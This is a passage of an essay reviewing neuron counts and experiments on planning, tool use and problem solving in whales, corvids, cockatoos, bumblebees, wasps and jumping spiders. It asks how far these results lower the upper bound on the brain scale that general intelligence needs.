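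Researchers risk choosing the brain region to suit the answer they expect. Total neuron count fails as a measure of intelligence for elephants, so they count neurons in the pallium instead. That count puts ravens far below chimpanzees, so they count only neurons in the associative areas. Both changes have good anatomical reasons, but the revised measure needs testing on species that did not prompt the revision.

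The long-finned pilot whale may be a harder case. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, studied the brains of ten whales from a hunt in the Faroe Islands. Using stereology, they counted an average of 198 neurons per whale in tissue samples, which gave a density of about 31 million neurons per cubic centimetre. The neocortex averaged 1,209 cubic centimetres, so it held about 37 billion neurons, almost twice the human number by the same method. They concluded that neuron numbers cannot explain why humans are cleverer than whales.

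Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think that stereology has greatly overestimated the number of neurons in whales. They obtained the right half of a minke whale's brain, divided its cortex into 148 blocks and used the isotropic fractionator on all of them. Doubling the result gave 3.2 billion cortical neurons, which is a quarter of the 12.8 billion in an earlier stereological study of the same species and close to the 3.4 billion that the formula for non-primate mammals predicts. They had no pilot whale, but a similar formula for whales and their hoofed relatives predicts about 3 billion for a short-finned pilot whale, a close relative of the species that Mortensen and colleagues studied.

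Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues blame undersampling, since the earlier minke study counted at most 215 neurons per brain, but this explanation is incomplete. If the sampling is random, counting few neurons makes an estimate noisier but does not bias it upwards. For 198 neurons, the random counting error is about 1/√198, or 7%. Uneven density across the cortex would add error in both directions, and all ten pilot whales had estimates between 29 and 46 billion neurons.

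At least one of the methods must therefore have a systematic error. The lower figure seems more likely, because it fits the pattern in dozens of other mammals. But the recount covers one animal, and if the antibody used to mark neurons missed some of them, the team would have counted those as other cells.

If the lower figure is right, pilot whales have more cortical neurons than macaques and fewer than chimpanzees. If the higher one is right, animals cannot be ranked by intelligence from the number of neurons in the pallium alone. The number of synapses might still be a better guide. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues note that a minke whale's cortical neurons have fewer dendritic spines, the small outgrowths where many synapses form, than a giraffe's. It is also unclear how clever whales are, since there is no solid behavioural evidence that they match great apes.

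### How far crows lower the bound

The upper bound needs only one working example, so the doubts about whales and elephants don't affect it. They do weaken any attempt to derive a lower bound from a steady decline in ability across species.

How far a crow lowers the upper bound depends on how many synapses it has, which we can estimate only roughly from neuron counts. A rook's brain has about 1/160 the mass of a human brain but 1/20 as many pallial neurons. If each of those neurons has as many synapses as a human one, the rook's pallium has roughly 8 trillion synapses, compared with 165 trillion in the human neocortex. This estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, since the number of synapses per neuron differs that much even between mice and macaques.

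Crows have small, light brains, which helps them fly but has no bearing on how many parameters a network needs. Their pallial neuron counts are within the range of monkeys, above a marmoset's and below a macaque's. If a rook solves a problem that macaques can also solve, it therefore lowers the bound on neuron count by a factor of only about two, although its brain is ten times lighter. Crows are more informative about problems that otherwise only apes can solve. For these problems, rooks and ravens lower the bound by a factor of about five to nine, while the weight of a rook's brain would suggest a factor of 50.

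## Experiments on reasoning and planning in crows and parrots

Great apes had succeeded at choosing a tool for use much later, and monkeys had failed. It therefore seemed that ravens could considerably lower the upper bound on the minimal scale of general intelligence if they succeeded too.

### Ravens that choose a tool for later

Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tested five hand-raised adult ravens, four in each of two tasks. In the tool task, a raven first learned that a stone of a certain size opened a box of food and that some other objects did not. The next day it saw the box again but had no stone. The experimenters took the box away and, an hour later in a different place, offered the bird a tray with the stone and three useless objects. They brought the box back 15 minutes after the bird chose. In the token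 task, the ravens learned over 35 trials to trade a token for food, then had to pick the token before the person who would trade with them appeared.

A raven choosing at random would have picked the right object a quarter of the time. The ravens picked the stone and later used it in 79% of trials. They picked the token in 143 of 144 choices, though they traded only 78% of the tokens they had picked. With a 17-hour delay, the success rates were 89% for the stone and 96% for the token. In the first trials, every bird chose the useful object, which habit can't explain. One raven also found her own way to open the box without the stone.

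Another test added a small treat to the tray. The ravens chose the stone or token over the treat in nearly three-quarters of trials when they had to wait 15 minutes for the better reward, and in every trial when they didn't have to wait. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens plan as well as apes. In the token task, the ravens did better than the orangutans, bonobos and chimpanzees in earlier studies.

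### Planning or association

Critics suspected that the ravens took the stone because they had come to like it, and not because they expected the box to return. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, tested this idea with a simulation. The simulated animal stores two kinds of number. One, v, is the value of doing something to an object, such as picking up the stone. The other, w, is the value of the object or situation itself. After each action, both move towards the value of whatever came next:

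change in v = α(u + w′ − v)

change in w = α(u + w′ − w)

Here u is the inborn value of what came next, w′ is its learned value, and α is the learning rate, which Lind set at 0.2. The food is worth 6. If the box starts with no learned value, the first success raises that value to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, and from then on reaching the box is a small reward in itself. With more practice, the stone gains learned value too, because it leads to the box. The animal usually chooses the action with the highest v, so it takes a stone from the tray without any idea of the future.

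Lind ran 500 simulated animals through the training and tests. They preferred the stone and token, chose them less often when a treat was on the tray and a delay followed, and chose them almost every time when there was no delay. The simulated animals did worse than real ravens in the tool task, perhaps because they began with no experience of objects or people. A simpler version of the model without w failed because its animals never learned to value an object that didn't bring food immediately.

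The simulation also reproduced the main results of a well-known tool-saving experiment with bonobos and orangutans, including the apes' lower success rate. The apes had received less training, and nobody had taught them beforehand that the other objects were useless. *Great apes can defer exchange*, a study of chimpanzees and orangutans, likewise concedes that its apes may have picked a token only because it had so often earned them food. Ravens may therefore match apes on these tests, but the tests may not require planning from either.

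If Lind is right, this choice requires at most 36 adjustable numbers. The simulated tool task has six objects or situations and five actions, so the model needs at most 6 × 5 = 30 values for actions and 6 for objects. But Lind gave the simulated birds every other skill, including the ability to recognise a stone and carry it. These skills probably take up far more of a raven's brain than the choice does.

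In *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*, Osvath and Kabadayi (2018) answered their critics by defining flexible planning as "making decisions about futures outside one's current sensory scope" in areas where the animal has no natural predisposition. Lind replied that the model meets this definition, although it cannot imagine anything.

They have also argued that the effect of the delay shows that ravens take account of how far away in time a reward is. Hoerl and McCormack (2019), in *Temporal updating, temporal reasoning, and the domain of time*, point out that in the test without a delay, the birds had just walked past the box or the person, so the reward was closer in space as well as in time. They also note that a raven can learn about a delay only by experiencing it. Repeated waits could make the stone less attractive without the bird thinking about the future. This seems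 enough to answer the argument, since Lind's simulation shows the same effect.

### A test that a favourite tool cannot pass

In a better test, the right tool would change from trial to trial. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) ran such a test in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*. The team included researchers who had published opposing views on animal planning, and it preregistered the method. The crows learned to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a platform and a hook with a food dispenser. In each trial, a crow could see one apparatus, with food in it, for a minute. Five minutes later, in another compartment, it chose from a tray with all three tools, a ball and a piece of apple. It could return to the apparatus ten minutes after that.

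The crows practised this sequence with the tube, so they had got the most food by using the stick. The test used the other two devices, so a crow that simply took its most valuable tool would choose the stick and fail.

Nine crows started training and four reached the test. Three of them chose correctly in 9, 7 and 7 of 10 trials, and the fourth in 3. Guessing would give 2 on average. None of the crows took the apple or the ball, so these may not have tempted them, but the three high scorers were still above chance when the team counted only the three tools as options.

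This result rules out a fixed preference for one tool. But the crows could have used a simpler strategy than planning: remembering the last apparatus and taking the tool that goes with it, since they had already learned each pairing. Boeckle and colleagues think an associative explanation is unlikely because of the gaps between seeing, choosing and using, but they don't rule it out. They suggest removing or destroying the apparatus while the crow watches, after which a crow that was planning should stop choosing the tool for it.

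In an earlier study, children under five remembered which problem they had seen but still chose at random between two tools that had both been useful before. The three crows therefore did something that can be difficult for young children, although they had needed 20 to 25 trials to learn the sequence.

*Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of bird cognition, puts more weight on another experiment with this species. The crows had to take a tool to one apparatus to get a second tool, then use that one to get food. They could not see one part of the problem from another, so they can't have been reacting only to what was in view.

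### Building tools and opening locks

Planning tests usually involve tools the animal already knows, but *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* (von Bayern, Danel and colleagues, 2018) tested whether crows could make a kind of tool they had never seen. Eight wild-caught crows first used long rods to push food out of a box. The team then replaced the rods with pieces that were too short to reach the food but could be fitted together, such as the barrel and plunger of a syringe. Without being shown how, four of the crows joined two pieces and reached the food after less than six minutes of handling the parts. The other four kept poking at the food with single pieces.

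Von Bayern and colleagues doubt that the crows jammed the pieces together by accident, through New Caledonian crows' natural habit of pushing sticks into holes, and only then noticed that they had a long tool. The crows pressed the pieces together steadily, which looks different from their usual probing for food, and took the result straight to the box. But three of the four made three to ten failed attempts first, so trial and error may have played some part.

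The team also checked whether the crows were joining pieces simply because they enjoyed it. The birds used a joined tool first in 79% of trials when a single piece was too short to reach the food, compared with 29% when a single piece would do. The difference was statistically significant for only two of the four crows. In a last test, where two joined pieces were too short, only one of three crows made tools from three and even four pieces.

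The best-known comparison with apes also rests on a single animal, a chimpanzee called Sultan. About a century ago, he joined two bamboo poles after he had handled them for more than an hour and a person had given him a hint by poking a finger into the hollow end. The crows were faster and had no hint, but they belong to a species that uses tools in the wild, and one chimpanzee can't show what chimpanzees in general can do.

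Goffin's cockatoos are parrots that readily explore objects. Auersperg, Kacelnik and von Bayern (2013), in *Explorative Learning and Functional Inferences on a Five-Step Means-Means-End Problem*, gave ten of them a box with a nut behind a window secured by five different locks. A pin held a screw, the screw held a bolt, the bolt held a wheel, and the wheel held a bar across the window. All the birds first had a chance to learn to open the bar without the other locks in place. Four then faced all five locks without help, and one of them opened them all within five sessions, or less than 100 minutes. Five others succeeded after watching a trained bird, receiving the locks a few at a time, or both.

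Five locks have 120 possible orders, but a bird that never retried a lock that was still stuck would need at most 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 attempts to find the right one, because only one lock can come off at a time and the bird can feel which one moves. Discovering how to remove each lock was probably harder, since each needed different movements. Once a bird had removed a lock, it later failed to remove it again in only 7 of 32 cases.

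The six successful birds then faced altered boxes. When one lock was missing, they chose the relevant lock first more often than chance predicts, so they weren't repeating a fixed routine. They did less well on other changes. When the researchers cut out the middle of the wheel so that it no longer held the bar, the birds correctly ignored the wheel and opened the bar, but they also wrongly went to the bar when the researchers had cut the screw. Auersperg and colleagues attribute the results to exploration, learning from consequences and "some sense of goal directedness", and warn against treating a remarkable solution as proof of advanced reasoning. *Mechanical Problem Solving in Goffin’s Cockatoos* (Baum, Rössler and colleagues, 2024) still describes the mechanisms behind such behaviour as largely unknown.

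Fast solutions can also have simple causes. *String-pulling in the Goffin's cockatoo (Cacatua goffiniana)* reports that seven of 12 cockatoos pulled up food on a string on their first trial. Seeing the food move closer with each pull may encourage a bird to keep pulling even if it doesn't understand the string. Hiding the food as it approaches would help distinguish the effect of this feedback from understanding. Wild cockatoos may also already pull in food.

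### A test battery for young ravens

Researchers running a single experiment can pick a task that suits their animal, which is harder to do with a fixed set of tasks. Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, adapted a set of tests that other researchers designed for apes and children. They gave eight hand-raised ravens nine tasks about the physical world and six about social cues, at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months of age. In a typical task, the experimenter hid food under one of three cups and moved the cups around, and the raven pecked at the cup it chose.

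The ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans at comparing quantities and reading a person's intentions. They were slightly worse at causal and communication tasks and clearly worse at spatial ones. Their scores hardly changed between 4 and 16 months of age. Pika and colleagues take this to mean that ravens mature very early, but it could also mean that the tests don't measure what older birds learn.

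A larger problem is that two monkey species, long-tailed macaques and olive baboons, had scored about as well as apes on the original tests. A similar score from a raven therefore doesn't show that it reasons like an ape rather than a monkey. For tasks that monkeys can also do, ravens barely lower the bound on the scale required.

Testing conditions also matter. Four species of parrot scored at chance across a similar battery of tests, although parrots do well in many other experiments. The ravens worked with two people who had raised them by hand, while the parrots worked with 14 people who had not raised them. A low score on such a battery is therefore weak evidence that a species lacks an ability.

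### Crows and nested brackets

People can nest one phrase inside another, as in "the mouse the cat chased ran". Some linguists regard this nesting, called recursion, as the feature that sets human language apart. In *Recursive sequence generation in crows* (2022), Liao, Brecht and colleagues trained two carrion crows to peck brackets on a screen in a nested order, such as { } and { [ ] }. They then showed the birds the two inner pairs together for the first time and rewarded them whatever order they chose.

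Four brackets have 24 possible orders, of which two are nested, so random pecking would produce a nested order 8% of the time. The crows produced a nested order in about 38% of trials and a crossed order, such as ( [ ) ], in about 18%. They nested about as often as children in an earlier study and more often than macaques, though the macaques caught up after more training.

Liao and colleagues considered two simpler strategies. A crow that only repeated adjacent pairs it had learned would close each bracket immediately and produce [ ], which the birds rarely did. A crow that only remembered positions would peck both opening brackets before both closing ones, but would cross the pairs as often as it nested them. Ruling out each strategy alone doesn't rule out a combination of the two, which could produce the nested order. The crow would use position to peck both opening brackets first, for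 example [ and then (. It would then choose ), because that always followed ( in training, and the remaining bracket would complete the nested order.

The crows then moved on to sequences of three pairs and nested about 43% of them, compared with less than 1% expected from random pecking. In the hardest trials, where brackets from the same position in training competed with each other, the rate was 31%. Liao and colleagues consider these trials compelling evidence of recursion, since memory for position alone can't explain them. These trials are the best evidence in the study, but they involved only two heavily trained birds, and ruling out a mixture of position and neighbour learning would require a separate test.

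A similar dispute concerns two crows that had seemed to calculate probabilities. According to *Apparent statistical inference in crows*, a simple reinforcement learning rule reproduces their choices. If the crows were comparing estimated probabilities, their accuracy should have depended on the ratio between the two probabilities, even when the difference between them was the same. Their accuracy did not depend on the ratio in this way, which is what the reinforcement learning rule predicts.

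### From several tasks to general intelligence

Pika and colleagues found that ravens had similar scores on physical and social tasks, and argue from this that ravens have general intelligence rather than separate skills for separate domains. But two unrelated skills can have the same average score. If one general ability produced the scores, ravens that did well on one kind of task should also tend to do well on the others. Testing this would take many more birds than the eight in the study.

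The successes described above also come from four species. They include planning by ravens, tool building by New Caledonian crows and lock opening by cockatoos, but no bird has been tested on all three. Three ravens succeeded with both tools and tokens, which is some evidence of breadth, but both tasks had the same structure.

Tool use may be less specialised than it once seemed. *Opportunistic Tool Use by Two Unexpected Corvid Species* (Giri and Garcia‐Pelegrin, 2025) describes Sunda crows and house crows at Singapore Zoo that picked up a hooked stick and used it to pull food out of containers, the first record of tool use in Sunda crows. Giri and Garcia‐Pelegrin suggest that the necessary abilities may be common across the crow family and appear when the environment requires them. This was a chance observation without controls, so it can't show how the birds arrived at the solution.

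A bird can still be intelligent if associative learning explains its behavior. Lind points out that related learning methods have beaten people at chess and Go. The upper bound depends on what a brain can do, however it does it, so an associative explanation changes only the ability that the bound applies to. If a raven only learned to value a stone, the experiment sets a bound for learning to value stones, and gives little evidence about how large a system must be to plan for a situation it has never met.

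The evidence is therefore strongest that crows and parrots learn about objects fairly quickly and flexibly. It supports the claim that they match apes on several tests, but not yet the claim that they match apes in general intelligence.

### Where apes and people are ahead

Apes have their clearest advantage in the spatial tasks of the test battery. This may not reflect a real limit in ravens, since they have passed advanced hidden-object tests in other studies, and Pika and colleagues suspect that their birds saw the experimenter as a rival for the food. Auersperg and colleagues also noted in 2013 that apes had completed sequences of five tool-using steps, while New Caledonian crows had completed only three. The cockatoo that opened five locks used no tools.

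Most proposed limits on animal thought apply to both apes and birds but not to humans. Hoerl and McCormack argue that animals keep an up-to-date model of the present but don't think about other times. A dog can find a bone it buried because it still represents a bone at that spot, so it doesn't need to remember burying it. People can also think of a particular day that will come only once, and work out what must happen before it. Povinelli and colleagues (2019) extend the limit to all domains, arguing that animals can reason about relations they perceive, but not about the more abstract roles that things play in a relation. Taylor (2020), in *Folks physics for crows?*, reviews growing evidence that New Caledonian crows, despite their skill with tools, don't reason about causes they cannot observe.

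Some of the human advantage depends directly on language. An experimenter can tell a person that a box will be back in 15 minutes, but a raven has to learn this by waiting. A single sentence can replace many trials and describe events the listener has never experienced.

However, language is neither enough nor necessary for choosing the right tool for a problem just seen. Four-year-olds can talk but fail to do this, while three crows managed a similar choice without language. For abilities that only humans have, experiments on birds cannot separate the contribution of language from that of a larger brain, because birds lack both.

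## Experiments on problem solving in bees and other small animals

Crows can solve problems that otherwise only apes can, which lowers the upper bound on the number of neurons needed by less than a factor of ten. Bees could lower it much further, because a bumblebee's brain has about a million neurons (Kovac 2026, *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems*), while a rook has 800 million in its pallium alone. In June 2026, a team in Finland reported that bumblebees had solved a version of a famous problem used to test chimpanzees. How far this lowers the bound depends on how the bees solved it.

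### The brain of a bee

Much of a bee's learning happens in its mushroom bodies, a pair of structures near the top of the brain that contain about a third of its neurons. Studies of flies and honey bees have shown roughly how these structures work. Each sight or smell makes a small percentage of the neurons fire, so different stimuli activate largely different sets of cells. These cells connect to a much smaller number of output neurons, which steer the insect towards a stimulus or away from it. When sugar arrives, a chemical signal changes the connections of the cells that have just fired, so the same stimulus then affects behaviour differently. This arrangement can link a colour to food within a few visits, but it is less obvious how it could let a bee plan a series of actions.

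Olli Loukola, senior author on the Finnish study, told Kovac that the number of neurons does not correlate with cognitive abilities. In *Social cognition in insects*, Chittka and Rossi take a similar view. They found no relation between neuron counts and the size of social groups across many species of bees, wasps and ants. But group size is a poor measure of how well an individual solves problems, so this is weak evidence against the link that researchers found in 111 species of birds. Chittka and Rossi also mention that differences in how well individual bees learn colours correlate with the density of synapse clusters in their mushroom bodies, which fits the idea that connections matter more than the number of cells.

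### A ball as a stepping stone

About a century ago, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler hung a banana out of reach of some chimpanzees, which stacked boxes and climbed up to it. Akshaye Bhambore, Loukola and colleagues adapted this problem for bumblebees in a paper in *Science*. In *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment*, Prisco describes a round arena 10 centimetres across and 3.2 centimetres high, in which a bee could walk but not fly. The "flower", a blue ring that the bees associated with sugar, was on the ceiling above one of four pits in the floor. A bee could reach it only by rolling a small foam ball into that pit and climbing on top.

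The bees had some relevant experience before the test. They had first found sugar in a blue flower on the floor, with a ball nearby. Then the researchers put the ball on top of the flower, and the bees pushed it off to drink. In University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*, Bhambore says the bees "had never been trained to roll the ball", but they had earned sugar by moving it. Bringing the ball to the flower and using it as a step were new in the test.

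Each bee had one test of up to 15 minutes, and about 75% of the experienced bees solved the problem. Bees that knew the flower but not the ball failed, as did bees that knew neither. According to Loukola, a bee must know that blue means food and must not be afraid of the ball. That is plausible, but every group that was familiar with the ball had also earned sugar by moving it, so the comparison can't show whether familiarity was enough or the bees needed the earlier reward for pushing.

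The bees may also have succeeded by luck. Bumblebees roll balls even without a reward, and a bee that keeps rolling one may eventually drop it into the right pit. If every ball had settled in a random pit and stayed there, only a quarter of the bees would have succeeded. But the bees could keep trying, and Loukola says in NPR's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* that some made more errors and carried on. Loukola also concedes that the bees in this first experiment might have been playing and solved the problem by chance. However, the success rate may understate what the bees can do. A few hung from the ceiling and tried to drink without the ball, and Bhambore told Kovac that the team could not count this as a success.

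The next experiments made luck less likely and also tested whether the bees were simply steering towards a flower they could see. *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026) describes the designs. In one, a barrier hid the flower from the place where the ball started. The bee had to find the flower, then take the ball through a small opening and into the pit. Of 22 bees, 16 (73%) succeeded, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly*. A longer course had three barriers, and some bees ran it with no flower, which helps to check how far bees will push a ball for its own sake.

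In the last experiment, each bee first saw the flower in one of two side compartments. During the test, the two compartments looked identical from where the ball started. Research4Life's *Il problem solving dei bombi* (2026), an Italian newsletter about animal research, reports that 23 of 30 bees took the ball to the correct compartment. If the bees had chosen at random, they would do at least this well about once in 380 repetitions.

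Of those 23 bees, 16 went to the correct compartment without first trying the wrong direction, so the other seven apparently started out wrong and corrected themselves. If the seven bees that failed also set off in the wrong direction, only 16 of 30 started correctly, which is about chance, and the result would depend on the corrections. Bees could also inspect the compartments before moving the ball and between moves. A bee that looked into the wrong compartment, found no flower and turned back would have needed persistence but not memory. The team has published its records of these inspections, so other researchers can check how often this happened.

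A bee that brings a ball to a flower and climbs on it may not have planned to do so, even if it remembers where the flower is. Bumblebees like rolling balls and return to places associated with sugar, so a bee might take the ball along and discover only at the flower that it can climb on the ball. Researchers could test this by lowering the flower until the bee can reach it from the floor. A bee with a plan should then leave the ball behind, much as New Caledonian crows joined tool parts less often when a single piece was long enough. Researchers could also offer a choice between the ball and an object too flat to help. Bhambore's team hopes to run a similar test with some objects that work and some that don't.

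The team describes the behaviour as similar to insight but does not claim to have observed insight. Research4Life reports that the cameras could not follow the bees' gaze and posture, which might have shown a sudden change before the bees solved the problem. Still, the hidden-flower experiments are hard to explain by aimless play alone. If later tests support the team's interpretation, about a million neurons are enough for a kind of problem solving that researchers had seen only in apes, elephants and some birds.

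### A box that no bee opened alone

In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) gave bumblebees a harder puzzle, modelled on the five-lock box that cockatoos had opened. Pushing a red tab turned a transparent lid and uncovered a drop of sugar water. A blue tab blocked the red one, so a bee first had to move away from sugar it could see and push the blue tab for no immediate reward.

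Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and one for 24. No bee opened a box, though one pushed a blue tab all the way. *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle box solutions via social learning* reports that 13 bees from two colonies learned without a demonstrator to open an earlier box that needed only one push.

Bees found the two-step box difficult even with training. They pushed repeatedly at the blocked red tab and ignored the blue one. Bridges and colleagues had to put sugar under the blue tab as well, then remove it gradually while increasing the final reward. The training took about two days.

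Each trained bee then foraged alongside an untrained one for 30 to 40 sessions of up to 20 minutes. Of 15 untrained bees, five later opened the box alone in a test without a reward, although none had ever received sugar for pushing the blue tab. In ten further solo sessions, two of the five opened at least ten boxes.

The successful observers probably didn't need to understand the box. Some demonstrators squeezed between the tabs in one continuous movement, and five of their ten observers learned. Other demonstrators pushed the blue tab, walked or flew around, and then pushed the red one, and none of their five observers learned. If the technique made no difference, all five successes would still fall in the first group about 8% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive.

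Observers often followed so closely that their antennae touched the demonstrator. Those that learned spent an average of 35 seconds per session following, and the others 16 seconds, a difference just short of statistical significance. Bridges and colleagues suggest that a bee following a squeezing demonstrator makes the same movement and reaches the sugar moments later. The bee can then connect the movement with the sugar through ordinary learning from rewards. When a bee pushes the tabs separately, more time passes between the first push and the reward, so the connection is harder to learn.

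Bridges and colleagues call this the first evidence that a nonhuman animal can learn from others something too complex to discover alone. The longest control experiment lasted 24 days, while an earlier study found that bumblebees forage for only about eight days on average. But the control bees lost interest in the closed boxes, so their failure doesn't prove that they were unable to solve the puzzle. Bridges and colleagues acknowledge that one bee in a million might solve it alone.

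The control bees' failures also help explain why Bhambore's bees succeeded. Rolling a ball under a flower, like pushing the blue tab, earns nothing by itself. Bhambore's bees had already received sugar for moving the ball, while the control bees had never received any for moving the blue tab. The demonstrators learned to push the tab only after the researchers added a temporary reward. This makes it more likely that the earlier reward for moving the ball helped Bhambore's bees succeed, and the ball experiment would be worth repeating without that reward.

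One cockatoo opened five locks without help in less than 100 minutes, while no bee opened a two-step box in up to 72 hours. Few experiments allow as direct a comparison between a bee and a bird, but the difference is weak evidence for a lower bound on the scale of general intelligence, because a cockatoo may live for decades and has a beak and feet that are good at handling locks.

### Strings, goals and empty places

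Other experiments have found that bumblebees can acquire surprising skills in simple ways. In *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling* (2016), bees learned to pull an artificial flower from under a transparent table. The researchers trained them in steps, covering first half of the flower, then three-quarters, and finally all of it, so that the bee had to pull a string. A few bees solved the task without training, and others learned the technique by watching.

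A bee that understood why pulling a string works should ignore a string with a gap in it. *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings in string-pulling tasks indicate means-end comprehension?* reports that inexperienced bees did not distinguish connected strings from broken ones. Experienced bees preferred connected strings, apparently by choosing whatever looked most like the strings that had worked before. New Caledonian crows also fail the test when they cannot see the food move as they pull, so the failure is not unique to small brains.

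Loukola had also trained bees to roll a ball to the centre of a platform for sugar. Science News' *Score! Bumblebees see how to sink ball in goal* describes how some untrained bees watched an expert, others saw the ball moved by a hidden magnet, and others saw no demonstration. Watching an expert helped most. The experts always moved the furthest ball, because the nearer ones had been stuck down during their training. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Ball-rolling bees reveal complex learning*, the observers moved the nearest ball instead, even when it was a different colour, so they were not copying the exact movement. They may have understood the goal, or learned that a ball in the centre goes with sugar and used the first ball they came to.

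Martin-Ordas (2024), in *Inferential reasoning abilities in wild-caught bumblebees*, adapted three tests of reasoning by exclusion from research on primates. In a test with two paper strips, a bee that finds one empty can pass by avoiding it. A version with two pairs of strips is harder. Each pair contains one sugar reward, so if a bee finds one strip empty, the other strip in that pair must hold sugar, while each strip in the second pair has only an even chance. A bee that only avoids the empty strip has no reason to prefer the certain one to the remaining two. The bees passed all three tests, which Martin-Ordas calls "consistent with inferential reasoning". This caution is sensible, because a habit of searching near the last empty place might also lead a bee to the right strip.

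### How few neurons such tasks need

Honey bees can learn a rule about sameness. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained them to fly past a colour at the entrance to a maze and then choose the arm marked with the same colour. The bees then applied the rule to patterns they had not seen in training, and bees trained with smells applied it to colours. In 2018 Alex Cope and colleagues reproduced this ability in a model of the mushroom bodies. The model's neurons respond less strongly to a stimulus that was just presented, so a weak response indicates repetition. To follow the rule, the model only needs to learn to approach whatever produces a weak response.

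In 2018 Scarlett Howard and colleagues trained honey bees to choose whichever picture had fewer shapes. When they added a blank picture, the bees tended to choose it, as if zero were less than one. But pictures with more shapes usually have more edges and finer detail. In 2021 HaDi MaBouDi and colleagues found that bees trained on typical number pictures had learned to use these other features. A simple network could also learn the task without counting.

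Bees that do count may need very few neurons to do it. In 2019 Vera Vasas and Lars Chittka built a counting circuit with only four model neurons. Bees fly close to a picture and inspect the shapes one at a time, so the circuit only has to register the change in brightness each shape produces and keep a running total. It doesn't have to pick out several shapes in one image.

*A neuromorphic model of active vision* (MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to recognising patterns. The model moves its view across an image, as a flying bee does, and passes the changing signal to model neurons that represent the lobula, a visual area of the insect brain. Repeated exposure to natural images, without any reward, tunes these neurons to edges at particular angles. A second stage, based on the mushroom bodies, then learns which patterns are paired with a reward.

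Real bees tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign by scanning only the lower half. University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* reports that the model did much better when it did the same. This probably helps because the lower half of a plus sign is mainly a vertical line, while the lower half of a multiplication sign is two slanting ones, so a few neurons that respond to angles can tell them apart. A small version of the network also recognised human faces.

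This study gives an upper bound on the minimum number of neurons needed for such tasks, although Chittka, who is also one of its authors, says in the university's announcement that it determines "the minimum number of neurons". The scanning movements make the task easier, but the model leaves out the neurons that control a real bee's flight. A bound for a complete animal or robot would have to include those neurons.

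### Cheap ability or wrong name

Suppose researchers use a task to test bees for an ability, such as counting or reasoning, and a tiny circuit also passes. If the task requires the ability, then the ability needs very little hardware. If it doesn't, then neither the circuit nor the bee has demonstrated the ability, and the result only puts an upper limit on the size needed for the task.

Chittka and Rossi describe an experiment in which paper wasps learned to choose colour A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. In each pair, the first colour was safe and the second came with an electric shock. When the wasps then met B and D together for the first time, they tended to choose B. This looks like transitive inference, the reasoning by which someone who knows that Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl concludes that Ann is taller than Carl.

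But suppose a wasp stores a single value for each colour and always chooses the higher one. To get all four training pairs right, its values must satisfy

v(A) > v(B) > v(C) > v(D) > v(E).

It follows that v(B) > v(D), so the wasp will choose B over D using only five stored numbers, without thinking about how the pairs are related. Chittka and Rossi acknowledge that the experiment may have other explanations.

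Whether this counts as inference depends on the definition. The wasps can rank things correctly from partial information, which takes little neural machinery, but the experiment didn't test whether they can combine two stated facts to reach a third. Counting also depends on the definition. Four neurons can keep a running total of events, but they cannot recognise that three dots, three sounds and three days have something in common.

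Route finding can seem harder than it is. Finding the shortest route through many points is a difficult mathematical problem if every possible route must be compared. Bumblebees quickly settle on efficient routes between flowers, but Meadows (2012), in *Understanding the Flight of the Bumblebee*, reports that a simple strategy may be enough. Finding a good foraging route does not mean that a bee has solved the general mathematical problem.

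The same dilemma applies to larger animals. A monkey that passes the five-colour test may also have stored one value for each colour, and Lind's simulation showed that a raven can choose the right tool for later without imagining the future. It would be inconsistent to accept a simple explanation for a bee but reject it for a crow because the crow has more neurons. The solution is to change the task until the simple strategy fails, as Martin-Ordas did by adding a second pair of strips. If an animal still passes, the simple strategy can't explain its success.

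### Detours by jumping spiders

The same dilemma arises with *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders and often approach them by long detours. In 2016 Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson tested 15 species of *Portia* and related spiders. Each spider started at the top of a tower, from which it could see two boxes, one with prey and one without. The boxes were too far away to jump to, and the platform under the tower stood in water, which these spiders avoid. The only dry routes were two roundabout walkways, one to each box.

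Once a spider had climbed down, it could no longer see the prey, and sometimes it had to walk past the wrong walkway before it reached the right one. All 15 species still chose the right walkway more often than they would have by chance. Cross and Jackson concluded that the spiders had planned the detour using some internal representation of where the prey was.

The spider may plan largely with its eyes. *Portia*'s main eyes see sharply but have a narrow field of view, so it examines a scene piece by piece. In 1999 Michael Tarsitano and Richard Andrew studied spiders looking at two routes, one of which had a gap. As the spiders scanned, they came to concentrate on the complete route. A spider could do this by following a path away from the prey with its eyes and turning back whenever the path breaks off. The complete path would then lead its gaze to the place where it should start walking,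 and it would only have to remember that place.

This would be much simpler than imagining two journeys and comparing them, but the spider would still choose its route before taking a step, so it is reasonable to call this a limited kind of planning. It also makes the first side of the dilemma more plausible here, that choosing between visible routes may need little hardware, because the spider can search the scene with its eyes instead of searching a mental copy. The strategy would not help with a route the spider cannot see from the start, or with a problem that has no visible path.

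### From separate skills to general intelligence

No experiment has shown an insect choosing among several tools for a problem it will meet later, as three New Caledonian crows did. Nor has any experiment shown an insect combining several of its own discoveries into a new solution, or working out a cause it cannot observe. Some of this evidence may be missing because no one has run a suitable test, and the ball experiment shows how quickly such a list can become outdated. But even if insects succeeded at all of these tasks, separate successes would be weak evidence of general intelligence.

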